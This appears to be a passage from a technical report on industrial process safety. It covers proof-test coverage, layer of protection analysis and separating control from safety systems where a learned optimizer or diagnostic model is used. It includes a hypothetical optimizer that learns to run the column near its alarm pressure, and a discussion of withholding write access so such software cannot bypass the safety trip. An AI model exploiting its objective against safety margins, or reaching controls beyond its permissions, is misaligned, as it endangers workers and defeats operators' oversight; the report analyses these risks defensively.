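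Engineers express this limit as proof-test coverage, the share of dangerous hidden failures that a test reveals. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses an invented valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year. Partial stroking reveals a stuck valve or a solenoid that does not vent, which together account for 0.009 failures a year. It does not reveal incomplete closure or "other unknown failures", which account for the remaining 0.007. Coverage is therefore 56 percent.

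With only a full test every four years, the valve's PFD is 0.032. A partial stroke every three months lowers it to 0.015:

PFD = (0.009 × 0.25)/2 + (0.007 × 4)/2 ≈ 0.015

Even stroking the valve every hour would not bring the PFD below 0.014, because the second term would stay the same. A model that interpreted the curves perfectly would not lower that limit either.

Full tests are imperfect too. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, give examples of what technicians leave out, such as checking for blockages in the impulse lines, the small tubes that carry pressure to a transmitter. Their formula has the same shape:

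PFD = C λT₁/2 + (1 − C) λT₂/2

Here C is the coverage, T₁ the interval between routine tests and T₂ the interval between complete ones. The example column's PFD of 0.0048 was calculated with C equal to 1. If the yearly test caught only 90 percent of hidden faults and a complete test took place every ten years, the PFD would be about 0.009.

The values people use for C are uncertain. *A Novel Approach to Estimating Proof Test Coverage for Emergency Shutdown Valves* (Kriescher, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reports that published estimates for these valves agree only moderately and rest mostly on opinion. A related thesis, *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes* (Kriescher, 2025), compares a conventional failure analysis with a fuzzy inference system, which turns expert judgment into graded rules. The two methods differed by up to 3 percent for full-stroke tests and up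 to 22 percent for partial-stroke tests. Kriescher concludes that the fuzzy method supports doubling both test intervals, but a gap of 22 percent is a reason to be careful with either method.

### Alarms and credited diagnostics

If a model only raises alarms, and the PFD calculation leaves it out, the plant is little worse off when the model misses a fault. The yearly test can still find the fault, and the trip is as reliable as its designers assumed.

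If the diagnostic is credited, however, the faults it catches are counted as detected, which lowers the calculated PFD, and the plant can use the reduction to justify a longer test interval. A fault that the model misses then stays hidden for longer. Since the plant now relies on the model for part of the trip's reliability, the model arguably belongs to usage level A2 and needs the evidence for that level.

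Credit also depends on how quickly faults are found and repaired. HSE counts partial stroking as a proof test, not a diagnostic, because the calculation assumes that a diagnostic finds a fault and someone corrects it within a very short time. If a solenoid fails the day after a quarterly stroke, the fault can go unnoticed for three months. A model that monitors continuously could make this delay much shorter, but only if someone acts promptly on its alarms, even over a holiday.

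### Testing the column's trip every three years

Suppose the column's owners believe that a model promptly catches 90 percent of hidden faults, and on that basis they test the trip every three years instead of yearly. If the model catches a share c, and repairs are quick enough to ignore, only the remaining faults wait for the test:

PFD = (1 − c) λτ/2

The failure rate λ is still 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and τ is now 26,280 hours. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

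| Test interval | Share of hidden faults the model catches | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | no model | 0.0048 |
| 3 years | 90% | 0.0014 |
| 3 years | 67% | 0.0048 |
| 3 years | 60% | 0.0058 |
| 3 years | none | 0.0145 |

The owners expect the probability of failure on demand (PFD) to fall by about 70 percent. If the model catches only 60 percent of faults, the PFD rises by 20 percent instead. The model must catch more than two-thirds of faults to lower the PFD, because tripling the test interval triples the contribution of every fault it misses. The mistake would not change the safety integrity level, since the expected PFD of 0.0014 and the actual PFD of 0.0058 are both in the SIL 2 band.

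The longer interval also raises the chance that a demand will expose a missed fault before a test does. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much less than 1, so that testing reveals faults before a demand occurs. With one demand a year, the column's figure is already 1 under yearly testing, and it would rise to 3 under three-year testing. If demands arrive at random, a hidden fault has about a 37 percent chance of being exposed by a demand before the next test under yearly testing, and about a 68 percent chance under three-year testing. If the demand comes first, the relief valve has to protect the column.

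### Why rare failures make coverage hard to measure

The owners would need to know whether coverage is nearer 90 or 60 percent, and they could not learn this from one trip. To be 95 percent confident that the model catches at least 90 percent of hidden faults, they would need to see it catch 29 in a row. At one fault per century in each trip, that would take about 3,000 years with one trip, or 30 years with 100 identical trips. To show only that three-year testing is no worse than yearly testing, they would need to see it catch eight in a row, which would take about 830 trip-years.

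Large plants can collect that much experience, but the result is still imprecise. In a worked example, Green and Bell count 14 dangerous failures among 750 devices over ten years. If a model had caught all 14, its true coverage could still be as low as 81 percent at the same level of confidence.

The records are also incomplete in ways that make the model look more accurate than it is. They omit faults that both the model and the proof test miss. When a technician repairs a valve after an alarm, nobody finds out whether it would have closed, so a false alarm may be counted as a correct detection. Longer intervals between proof tests make the problem worse because the plant has fewer chances to find faults that the model missed.

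### Classifying failure reports in the APOS project

Much of the evidence on hidden failures is in short notes that technicians write after tests and repairs. In Norway, a joint industry project called APOS (Automated process for follow-up of safety systems) has worked on turning such notes into usable data. The project began in 2019 and brought the research institute SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology together with suppliers and oil companies, including Equinor and Aker BP (Ottermo, 2023, *New knowledge and specifications for a safe and more efficient process sector*).

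*Technical Language Processing for Efficient Classification of Failure Events* (Ottermo, Håbrekke and colleagues, 2021) estimates that classifying almost 30,000 failure reports by hand for a reliability handbook took about four person-years. Technicians can choose a failure mode from a list, but at one offshore facility they chose "other" or "unknown" in more than half the reports over six months.

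The project's basic rule for classifying failures needs no machine learning. The failure mode determines whether a failure is dangerous, and how it was discovered determines whether it counts as undetected. For example, if a shutdown valve fails to close during a scheduled test, the failure is dangerous and undetected. A language-processing model would have to extract the failure mode and how the failure was discovered from the text.

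To see how consistently people could do this, Ottermo and colleagues asked 20 specialists to label the failure modes in 25 reports on shutdown valves. Agreement averaged 41 percent and ranged from 13 to 68 percent. Some of the disagreement was trivial, because participants highlighted different numbers of words for the same failure, but some came from ambiguous wording in the reports. "Valve does not move" could mean that the valve failed to open or failed to close, and "alarm on closing time" had at least three plausible readings. This uncertainty would carry over to a model trained on such labels. Some of the model's errors would also be more serious than others, because classifying a dangerous failure as harmless lowers the estimated failure rate and makes a longer test interval look safe.

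Later APOS work continued to rely on rules and people. *Towards standardized reporting and failure classification of safety equipment* (2023) proposes semi-automated classification, and SINTEF's *Potential for automated follow-up of safety equipment* (2023) suggests prompts that help technicians write clearer reports. The successor project, APOS 2.0, has concentrated on data formats that different computer systems can read. In *APOS 2.0*, Lundteigen and Håbrekke (2026) describe a pilot in which operators share failure data on gas detectors and shutdown valves to update the handbook. They expect the structured data to make AI more useful later.

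### Counting real trips as tests

A real trip also provides evidence that the equipment works. Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand examine when plants may count a trip as a test in *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?* (2011). They consider equipment that operates often for routine reasons and rarely in an emergency, and they count only the routine operations as tests. If each of these operations reveals every kind of hidden fault and is followed by a thorough inspection, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is approximately the failure rate multiplied by the mean time between operations.

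If the example column's operators used the trip's steam valve for four planned stops a year, the formula would give about 0.0024, half the figure for yearly testing. That figure is too optimistic, because a stop from the control room tests the valve but not the pressure transmitter. Redundancy can also hide faults. If any two of three detectors can start a trip, a successful trip does not show that all three worked. Software could check the logs for each detector's response and the valve's closing time, and much of this requires no learned model.

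By the same arithmetic, a plant that trips more often appears to have a more reliable trip. Jin and colleagues warn against designs that depend on frequent spurious trips for their reliability. They also saw little evidence that plants systematically record demands, although the standards call for it.

### Evidence for a longer interval

Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes IEC 61511 as requiring plants to derive the test frequency from a PFD calculation for the system "as installed in the operating environment". A vendor's accuracy figure from other equipment would not be enough for the column's owners.

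A sounder approach would be to keep the yearly test and run the model alongside it without taking credit for it. For every fault a test finds, engineers would record whether the model had already flagged it. Plants with the same valves in similar service could pool their results. Engineers could also create faults on a spare valve, such as by restricting the solenoid's vent or tightening the packing around the stem. This would produce many trials quickly, but only of faults that someone had thought of. In HSE's example, unknown failures make up more than a third of the total.

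The PFD calculation should then use the low end of the plausible range for coverage and the plant's actual repair times. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) and Vatn's *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data* give methods for revising intervals as experience accumulates. A smaller first increase in the interval is also easier to defend. With a two-year interval, the column's model would break even at 50 percent coverage, and catching five faults in a row would support that level of coverage with 95 percent confidence.

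### Keeping the diagnostic tool read-only

A diagnostic tool needs data from the trip but doesn't need to send it commands. At the refinery that Promsricha and colleagues studied, interfaces copy measurements from the controllers into a database, and users on the business network reach the data through a buffer zone between the plant and business networks. A model on the business network can therefore read stored valve positions without connecting to a controller. For older plants, *Digitalization of safety using digital twins in engineering and operation* (Ottermo, Håbrekke and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar gateway between the plant and office networks.

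How well this protects the SIS depends on what enforces the direction of data flow. If a user account setting makes the tool read-only, an error or an intruder could change that setting. A data diode removes this risk because its hardware passes data only one way, although other shared data paths may remain.

Partial-stroke testing needs more care because the test moves the valve. The SIS or the valve's own test device can start the stroke on a schedule engineers have approved, and the model can read the curve afterward. If the model could start strokes itself, the connection would no longer be read-only, and a software fault could move the steam valve during production.

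## How layer of protection analysis counts a learned optimizer

Proof tests and diagnostics affect only the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD). To estimate how often the example column might rupture, engineers must combine that PFD with figures for the controller, the alarm and the relief valve. Process plants usually do this with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the PFD of each independent layer. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), companies developed LOPA in the 1990s as a simplified method that relies on conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates. IEC 61511 describes LOPA in an informative annex, so plants can use other methods.

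### From a scenario to a frequency

A LOPA team starts with a scenario, which links one cause to one consequence. On the column, the cause might be a failure of pressure control and the consequence a rupture. The team estimates how often the cause occurs, decides which safeguards qualify as layers, and multiplies that frequency by each layer's PFD. It repeats this for every other cause of the same consequence, adds the results, and compares the total with a tolerable frequency.

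British industry and regulators set out the full formula in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which they wrote after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. In words, it is:

frequency of the consequence = sum over all causes of (initiating frequency × enabling conditions × PFDs of the layers × conditional modifiers)

An enabling condition is the probability that a circumstance necessary for the accident is present. For example, a tank can overflow only while someone is filling it. A conditional modifier is the probability of an event after a release, such as the vapor igniting. The calculation for the column cautiously sets both to 1. All its figures are illustrative.

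| Step | Frequency or PFD | Running total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | 0.1 a year | 0.1 |
| Operator does not respond to the alarm in time | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Trip does not close the steam valve | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Relief valve does not open | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The result is one rupture in two million years. The illustrative target is 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in 100,000 years, so the column meets it by a factor of 20.

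Teams often run the calculation backward to find how reliable a trip must be. Without the trip, the column would rupture 1 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, ten times the target, so a trip with a PFD of 0.1 would just meet the target.

British guidance bases the target frequency for a scenario on the number of people who might die. A scenario that could kill one person is broadly acceptable below 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, but one that could kill 11 to 50 people is broadly acceptable only below 1 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The United States has no such national figures, so companies choose their own targets.

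The running total also shows that control failures raise the column's pressure to the trip point only about once a century. If the trip is called on once a year, as the earlier examples assumed, nearly all demands have other causes, and each cause needs its own line in the sum.

### What a safeguard must do to count

The British guidance requires a layer to be effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, it must detect the problem, determine what to do and act in time, without help from any other layer. A second pressure transmitter with its own alarm is therefore only part of a layer, which also needs an operator with enough time to respond and a working valve to close.

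AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety lists seven attributes of an independent protection layer: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* (2018) calls independence the key criterion and notes that the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario and not in another. On the column, the alarm can count as a protection layer if the initiating event is a stopped cooling water pump, but not if it is a frozen transmitter that the alarm shares with the controller.

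A LOPA team should give the optimizer itself no credit as a protection layer. It may well cut the steam when the pressure rises, perhaps sooner than an operator would, but it is not independent when its own moves caused the rise. It also has no equivalent of a proof test, and its developers may retrain it without the formal review that a change to a protection layer requires.

The British guidance reaches the same conclusion about simpler software that helps operators track tank filling. It treats this software as part of normal control and warns teams to look for operators who have come to rely on it.

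An optimizer that prevents upsets gets little credit under these rules, because its benefit could appear only as a lower initiating event frequency, and IEC 61511 limits how low that frequency can be.

### Limits on credit for the control system

IEC 61511 limits what a team may claim for a basic process control system (BPCS) that does not meet the standard. These limits changed slightly between the 2003 edition and the current 2016 edition.

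| Limit | 2016 edition | 2003 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest frequency of dangerous BPCS failures that a team may assume | 10⁻⁵ per hour (clause 8.2.2) | 10⁻⁵ per hour (clause 8.2.2) |
| Largest risk reduction for one BPCS layer | 10 or less (clause 9.3.2) | below 10 (clause 9.4.2) |
| Number of BPCS layers in one scenario | one if the BPCS started the event, two if it did not (clause 9.3.4) | no set number |

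A rate of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour is about 0.09 a year, which most companies round to 0.1. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, says in a podcast by his consultancy, Kenexis, that no other clause draws as many complaints. He concedes that the figure is pessimistic, since it implies about ten dangerous failures a year in a plant with 100 control loops. He defends it because safety integrity level (SIL) 1 for a continuously acting function begins at the same rate, so a team that claimed a lower rate would be claiming a SIL 1 controller without having designed one. Plants also tend to change control loops without formal review. Under the British guidance, even a good operating record does not justify a lower figure.

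The limit on the number of layers would matter if the column's BPCS also had an automatic function that reduced the steam at high pressure. After a failure of pressure control, the team could credit either that function or the alarm, but not both. Marszal explains in another episode of the Kenexis podcast that two BPCS functions sharing only a central processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but a fault tree shows that they cannot reach 1,000. To be credited, the alarm would also need its own transmitter and input card. Some companies instead give no credit to any BPCS layer once the BPCS has failed. Under that rule, the column would rupture 5 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, still within the target.

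The British guidance applies the minimum failure rate of 0.1 a year to everything that carries out normal control, taken as a whole, including operators. On that reading, an optimizer that writes setpoints or moves valves belongs to the basic process control system (BPCS), and a team cannot give the controller and the optimizer separate, lower figures. A loop with a new optimizer could cause trouble far more often than the minimum rate, and leaving the old 0.1 in the worksheet would then understate the risk.

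### Excursions without a failure

AIChE defines an initiating event as the minimum combination of failures or errors that can start an incident. Some optimizer problems fit this definition, such as a software crash or a response to a faulty measurement. Events caused by an optimizer working as its developers intended are harder to classify. Suppose the column's optimizer has learned to save cooling by running near the alarm pressure. On a hot afternoon, the condenser can't remove enough heat and the pressure passes the alarm point. No device has failed, so a team that took its event frequencies from maintenance records would leave this event out.

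Such omissions are fairly common with ordinary equipment. The British guidance cites an HSE review of sample LOPAs that found incomplete lists of initiating events, so the teams that did the analyses may have underestimated the demands on their protection layers.

The scenarios usually come from a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guide words such as "no" and "more" to each part of the process. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* that HAZOP assumes problems arise only from deviations from the design intent. HAZOP can still work for the column under this assumption, because "more pressure" is a deviation whatever causes it, and the team will list the optimizer among the causes if someone thinks of it.

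Qi and colleagues extend the method to cover how developers built a model and how it works internally. In their example, an underwater vehicle that docks itself, they trace poor predictions to labeling mistakes and missing data. This would help with a badly trained optimizer, but the example covers the vehicle's object detection and leaves out the reinforcement learning that plans its motion, which is closer to what an optimizer does. A HAZOP team for the column would also need to ask what the optimizer's objective rewards, since a model trained without mistakes can still optimize an objective that ignores the distance to the trip.

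A workable solution is to define the initiating event as any rise past the alarm point that results from the optimizer's moves, whatever the cause. The event then gets its own line in the LOPA, and the team can check which layers still apply. The trip and the relief valve do, as long as they are independent of the optimizer. The alarm is less certain because, if the optimizer only advises, the operator who accepted a bad recommendation must also respond to the alarm. Primatech gives this sort of overlap as a reason to deny credit, so the plant could lose the alarm as a layer under advisory use, the least intrusive arrangement, but might keep it under direct control.

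The base case uses 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the column's target and leaves 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ for all other causes. If no other cause used any of that remainder, the column could have 1.9 optimizer excursions a year and still meet its target with credit for the alarm, but only 0.19 a year, or about one every five years, without it.

An optimizer can also change the result through the enabling conditions. Suppose a team assumes that loss of cooling is dangerous only at full boil, and that the column runs at full boil for a fifth of the year. An optimizer that kept it there all year would make that scenario five times as frequent. The British guidance warns that operating conditions like this may change for commercial reasons without anyone revisiting the LOPA.

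### How many quiet years support a low frequency

A team that gives the optimizer its own line needs a frequency for it. The natural evidence is a period of operation without an excursion, but such a record supports a much weaker claim than people tend to expect. If excursions occur at random at an average rate of f a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−fT). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which so quiet a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

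e^(−fT) = 0.05, so f = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

| Time without an excursion | 95% upper bound on the frequency |
|---|---|
| 35 days | 31 a year |
| 4 years | 0.75 a year |
| 16 years | 0.19 a year |
| 30 years | 0.1 a year |
| 300 years | 0.01 a year |

The first two rows match the length of the learning algorithm's first continuous run at Yokkaichi and its reported service since then. The published accounts do not show whether the pressure there ever passed an alarm point. Even if it never did, four years would be too short to support the frequency of 0.1 a year that LOPA teams usually assume for an ordinary control loop. A single excursion would raise the service needed to support that figure from 30 years to about 47.

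The bound is deliberately conservative, and the true rate may be far lower. A team that accepted 50 percent confidence would need only about seven years without an excursion to claim a rate of 0.1 a year. The team may not need a rate that low. With credit for the alarm, the column can tolerate 1.9 excursions a year, and 19 months without one would support that rate at 95 percent confidence. The team would need 16 years without an excursion if the alarm received no credit.

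Pooling records from several plants would shorten the wait, as it does for valves. Thirty columns could collect 30 years of experience in one year. But if they all ran the same model, they would share its mistakes, and a single hot summer could trigger those mistakes in every column at once. Simulated years are easy to generate, but a frequency based on them includes the simulator's errors.

### Whether retraining restarts the count

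Strictly speaking, retraining restarts the count, because it gives the optimizer new parameters and the years without excursions were recorded under the old ones. If the column's owners retrained every year and restarted the count each time, the upper bound would never fall below three excursions a year.

Discarding the plant's operating history after a small update seems too harsh, because a retrained model may behave almost exactly like its predecessor, and engineers keep that history when they retune ordinary controllers. The owners could compare the two versions by running both on the same recorded data. But close agreement on ordinary days is weak evidence of how the new version will respond to a rare event such as a loss of cooling. Retuning a simple controller is easier to judge, because an engineer can calculate how it will respond to a disturbance that has never happened.

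Another option is to treat the record as evidence about how the owners produce models. Thirty quiet years with thirty yearly versions would support a claimed rate of 0.1 a year for versions made by the same training procedure, checked by the same tests and confined by the same limits. That rate would be an average, so one bad version could be much worse. The claim would lapse if the owners changed the procedure or if the plant changed, for example through a new feed or a smaller condenser.

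Restarting the count after every retraining is the safer rule for a column with little margin. It also gives owners who want a long record a reason to retrain rarely.

### The independence assumption and Cyber LOPA

The main criticism of LOPA is that it multiplies PFDs even when the layers are not fully independent. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) recommends a fault tree for layers that depend on one another or on the initiating event. A fault tree can represent a shared component explicitly, but it requires specialized tools and expertise.

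A small dependence between safeguards can outweigh everything else in the calculation. IEC 61511 gives the example of deposits that plug both a relief valve and the sensors of the safety instrumented system (SIS). Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that deposits have disabled both the column's trip and its relief valve. The chance that both fail is then about 0.00105, instead of the 0.00005 found by multiplying their separate PFDs. The rupture frequency rises from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ a year, just over the target, although the separate PFDs have barely changed.

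Layers that look separate on paper may also be parts of the same system. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a gasoline overfill in a unit that recovers vapor at fuel terminals. The overfill protection depended on the BPCS and failed along with it. The failure held the liquid valves open, and gasoline flowed through the unit and out of its air vent. The over-temperature protection and emergency shutdown also relied on the BPCS. HSE told operators to physically inspect the equipment and compare it with their drawings and LOPAs.

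Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, extend the method to deliberate attacks. Even where the BPCS and the SIS have separate sensors, processors and valves, a data link often connects them, so an attacker who takes over the BPCS may be able to reach the SIS. The chance that an attack disables the SIS becomes:

P = a + bc − abc

Here a is the probability of a successful direct attack on the SIS, b the probability of a successful attack on the BPCS, and c the probability that an attacker can get from the BPCS to the SIS. Cyber LOPA replaces the product of the two systems' failure probabilities with the probability that both fail together.

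In a case study of a chemical reactor that could overflow, ordinary LOPA required a trip that reduced risk by a factor of 113. With a at 0.003, b at 0.033 and c at 0.043, the required factor rose to 500. Both factors fall within SIL 2, so a company that specified only "SIL 2" could buy a trip that didn't reduce risk enough. If a exceeded about 0.007, no trip would meet the target, however reliable its hardware.

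These probabilities are much less certain than valve failure rates. Tantawy and colleagues based theirs on their own penetration tests and a public database of vulnerabilities, and acknowledge that no agreed data exist. The case study is more useful for showing how sensitive the requirement is to the data link than for the figure of 500.

A team could apply the same approach to an optimizer with no attacker involved, by estimating how often its excursions coincide with a failed trip instead of assuming the two are unrelated. Cyber LOPA has no term for a controller that raises the pressure while working normally, so the team would have to add one, and the same 3/T bound would apply to the frequency in that term.

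## Separate and integrated control and safety platforms

The basic process control system (BPCS) and the safety instrumented system (SIS) can share more than the data link that Cyber LOPA considers. At some plants they share a network, an engineering workstation (the computer on which engineers write programs and load them into controllers) or even a processor. A learned optimizer runs on the control side, so its faults, or mistakes in setting it up, could affect the safety trip through anything the two systems share.

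### Four ways to connect the two systems

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, describes four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Data link | Network | Engineering workstation | Logic solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | none | separate | separate | separate |
| Interfaced | simple link | separate | separate | separate |
| Integrated | over the network | shared | often shared | separate |
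| Common | inside the controller | shared | usually shared | shared |

Suppose an engineer makes a mistake while reprogramming the example column's pressure controller. If the systems are air-gapped, the mistake can affect the trip only through the process. The pressure may rise and the trip may have to act, but the trip's settings and logic do not change. The two systems often come from different makers, so they are also less likely to contain the same software fault.

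In an interfaced arrangement, a link joins the two logic solvers. Most of the data flows out of the SIS, so that operators can see the state of the trip on their usual screens. Ed Marszal explains in the Kenexis podcast that bypass signals and resets after a trip routinely go into the SIS. A control-side fault that sent a bypass signal by mistake could disable the column's trip, but it could not rewrite the trip logic if the link accepts only bypass and reset signals.

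An integrated platform keeps separate logic solvers but puts them on one network, often with one workstation. A faulty control device could flood the network and blank out the trip's status display. The trip should still work, because its own wiring connects the transmitter, logic solver and valve. The workstation is a bigger concern because an engineer who opened the wrong program could load a control change into the safety system, and usually only password protection prevents this.

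On a common controller, a mistake in the pressure control program could use up processor time or memory that the trip needs. Some makers prevent this with separate processors inside the same unit. The Association found few common systems in use in 2017, while integrated ones were spreading. Products for all four arrangements carry third-party certificates to IEC 61508, so a plant cannot choose among the arrangements by certification alone.

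Even rare mistakes can matter if they cross from the control system into the safety system. In the illustrative figures, the column's trip develops a hidden hardware fault about once a century. If control changes also disabled the trip once a century, and only the yearly test revealed this, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) would roughly double, to almost 0.01. At 50 control changes a year, that would mean one change in 5,000 disabling the trip.

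### What IEC 61511 and the Norwegian rules require

The main requirement is clause 11.2.4 of IEC 61511. If a company does not intend to qualify its BPCS to the standard, it must make the SIS separate and independent "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised". That phrase permits a good deal of sharing, and Marszal calls it backpedaling. Notes to the clause let the two systems exchange operating information and even use the same devices, provided a BPCS failure cannot compromise the trip. Tantawy and colleagues say the standard strongly recommends complete separation, including power supplies, which is stricter than the clause.

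A company could instead qualify the whole BPCS as a safety system. Marszal sees virtually no reason to do so, because every setpoint change would then need formal approval. An optimizer that adjusts setpoints every few minutes could not operate under that requirement.

Clause 11.2.2 covers anything in the SIS that is not part of a trip, such as an alarm that compares a valve's actual position with its commanded one. If it could interfere with a trip, it must meet the requirements for the highest safety integrity level (SIL) it could affect. To run the optimizer on the same logic solver as the SIL 2 trip, the column's owners would have to either prove that no fault in the optimizer could interfere with the trip or make the optimizer itself meet the SIL 2 requirements, which most current machine learning cannot do.

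Clause 11.7.3 of the standard also requires that a failure of the engineering workstation not impair the trips, which may mean disconnecting the workstation while the plant runs. Marszal says in a later Kenexis episode that good SIL 3 safety controllers generally tolerate a connected workstation, but the manuals for many well-known SIL 2 controllers tell users to unplug it. Users often ignore this instruction. An owner who wants a permanently connected shared workstation should check the manual before buying the controller.

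Norway's offshore rule, in Havtil's *Process safety system*, is shorter and requires the safety system to be able to perform its functions independently of other systems. Under the guideline, this system is additional to the control system, and an interface between the two is acceptable if it does not harm the safety system. Havtil's 2025 letter on AI cites only this offshore rule, but its regulations for onshore plants contain the same requirement, so a Norwegian owner of the column would also have to meet it. A common controller would be hard to defend under this requirement because the trip would depend on the same unit as the pressure control.

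### The arguments for integration

With a gateway between two systems, engineers must match each signal in one system to an address in the other. If they get one wrong, the operator's screen could show the column's trip as active when it is in bypass. A single database removes much of this work.

Control Global's *Panel Debates Virtues of Integrated, Interfaced Safety Systems* (2011) reports a discussion at an event held by the supplier ABB. Several plant engineers argued that integrated systems do better over the long term because of their built-in diagnostics. One pointed out that a shared platform can update all its controllers automatically, so nobody has to keep track of which version each logic solver runs. The market research firm ARC credits integration with lower training and engineering costs and easier maintenance.

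Suppliers make a similar case. In *How integrated SIS can boost efficiency*, written for Rockwell Automation, Prosak and Dornan argue that a common architecture needs fewer interfaces and tools and less specialized knowledge. Their argument is mainly about cost, but it has some bearing on safety, because technicians are less likely to make mistakes on equipment they use every day.

### The arguments for separation

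Some of the same features are reasons to keep the systems apart. An update sent to every controller spreads any new fault to all of them. If one team maintains both systems, a technician who misunderstands a setting may get it wrong in both. Process Online's *Integrating control and safety* describes separate and diverse hardware and software as the best protection against such errors.

The 61508 Association notes that a plant using two makers gets some of this diversity without planning for it. On a single-supplier platform, the supplier has to build the diversity in deliberately and have an outside body certify it. The plant also has to keep the safety work separate, with dedicated documents and test procedures and preferably dedicated engineers. Engineers change the BPCS far more often than the SIS, and physical separation lets them do so without touching safety equipment.

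The Association also judges that security risk rises with integration. Attackers can target the safety system itself, as they did in 2017 when they reached a safety controller at a plant in the Middle East.

### Evidence and positions

Little evidence compares the arrangements directly. Bill Goble of the safety consultancy exida told the 2011 panel that he had expected integrated systems to be less secure than interfaced ones, but that his company's testers needed about the same time to defeat either kind, half an hour to an hour. He considered the engineering workstation the real weakness, because it gives access to both the control and safety systems. The tests are old, and Goble did not name the products or say how many the testers had tried.

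Based on figures from the Cyber LOPA case study, the chance that an attack disables the SIS is roughly 0.0044 with a data link and 0.0030 without one. Removing the link therefore lowers the risk by about a third. The remaining risk comes from direct attacks on the SIS. A full air gap would probably reduce those too, since some of them would arrive over the control network. Neither Goble's tests nor this calculation covers ordinary engineering mistakes, which are probably more common than attacks.

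Suppliers disagree about how far to integrate control and safety systems, and Emerson and ABB each defend the design they sell. Emerson's *The Question of Common, Integrated, and Interfaced Safety Instrumented Systems* argues that the usual objections apply to common platforms but not to integrated ones. Emerson's safety logic solvers have separate hardware, a different operating system and a separate safety network. ABB went further with its 800xA HI system, which shares a processing unit with the control system, according to ABB Review's *Integrated but separate*.

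The 61508 Association accepts integrated and common systems but warns that a common one may require significant extra organizational and technical measures. Plant engineers in the audience at the 2011 panel were divided, and one wanted all inputs and outputs completely separate. Goble thought the choice mattered less than the analysis behind it. He said a second box from another vendor does not guarantee more safety if a common cause can still disable both.

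An integrated platform with its own safety logic solver seems defensible for the example column, but a common controller does not. Sharing the processor would save one controller, but the owners would then have to prove that no fault in the optimizer or the pressure control could affect the trip. If they could afford only one further separation, Goble's experience suggests that it should be a dedicated safety workstation.

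### Where the optimizer runs

*"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen et al., 2024), a review that the risk consultancy DNV prepared for Havtil, explains that AI can enter control functions more easily than trips because plants separate control from safety. The requirements for control software are therefore not particularly strict. This leniency toward the optimizer is justified only to the extent that the two systems are actually separate.

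An optimizer can run inside a BPCS controller, where it responds quickly and does not depend on the network. But if it overloads the controller, pressure control may fail. A trip with its own logic solver can still close the steam valve, whereas the overload might delay a trip that shares the controller. Markussen and colleagues point out that a manual override is not an independent barrier if it runs on the same hardware as the AI. On the column, the optimizer and the button that switches it off could freeze at the same time.

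A plant server avoids that problem. If the server crashes, the BPCS controllers can hold their last setpoints, and the operator can still take over through them. But a server usually has more user accounts, software updates and connections to the office network than a controller. On an integrated platform, the server may also be able to reach the safety logic solver unless a firewall blocks the traffic.

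An optimizer in the cloud needs measurements from the plant, which can be sent over a one-way connection. Direct control also requires an electronic connection into the plant for setpoints. If the optimizer only advises, the plant does not need that connection, because operators can type in the recommendations they accept, as they did in the first months at Yokkaichi. The supplier might also be able to replace the model remotely, so the plant would need to control when a new version takes effect.

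### Write permissions, zones and one-way links

Wherever it runs, the optimizer has no need to write to the SIS. The permissions below are an illustration for the column.

| Item | Optimizer | Operator | Shift supervisor | Safety engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam flow setpoint | write, within limits | write | read | read |
| Trip status and pressure reading | read | read | read | read |
| Trip reset and bypass | no access | read | write | read |
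| Trip settings and logic | no access | no access | read | write, after formal approval |

These permissions have to apply to individual signals, not just to whole systems. Suppose operators request a bypass through the BPCS, which passes the request to the SIS. An optimizer with permission to write anywhere in the BPCS could set that request and disable the trip without its own connection to the SIS. Rockwell Automation's *HMI Considerations in Safety Systems* advises developers to create a table of the data points that operator screens can reach, limited to those the screens need. The same method would suit an optimizer.

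Marszal describes a stronger arrangement in another Kenexis episode. Operators see the safety system on their normal BPCS screens but cannot bypass anything there. Bypasses, and possibly resets, go through a dedicated workstation in the shift supervisor's office. This also leaves a record of who made each change.

Under clause 11.7.4.3, people may turn write access to the trip's settings and logic on or off only through a controlled, documented process at the engineering interface. Some controllers also have a physical switch that blocks program changes while it is in the "run" position. Marszal recommends leaving it in that position on a small plant where an engineer can walk to the controller in under a minute. He is less sure about remote gas fields where, unlike at the column, someone might have to drive for an hour and risk exposure to hydrogen sulfide just to turn the switch.

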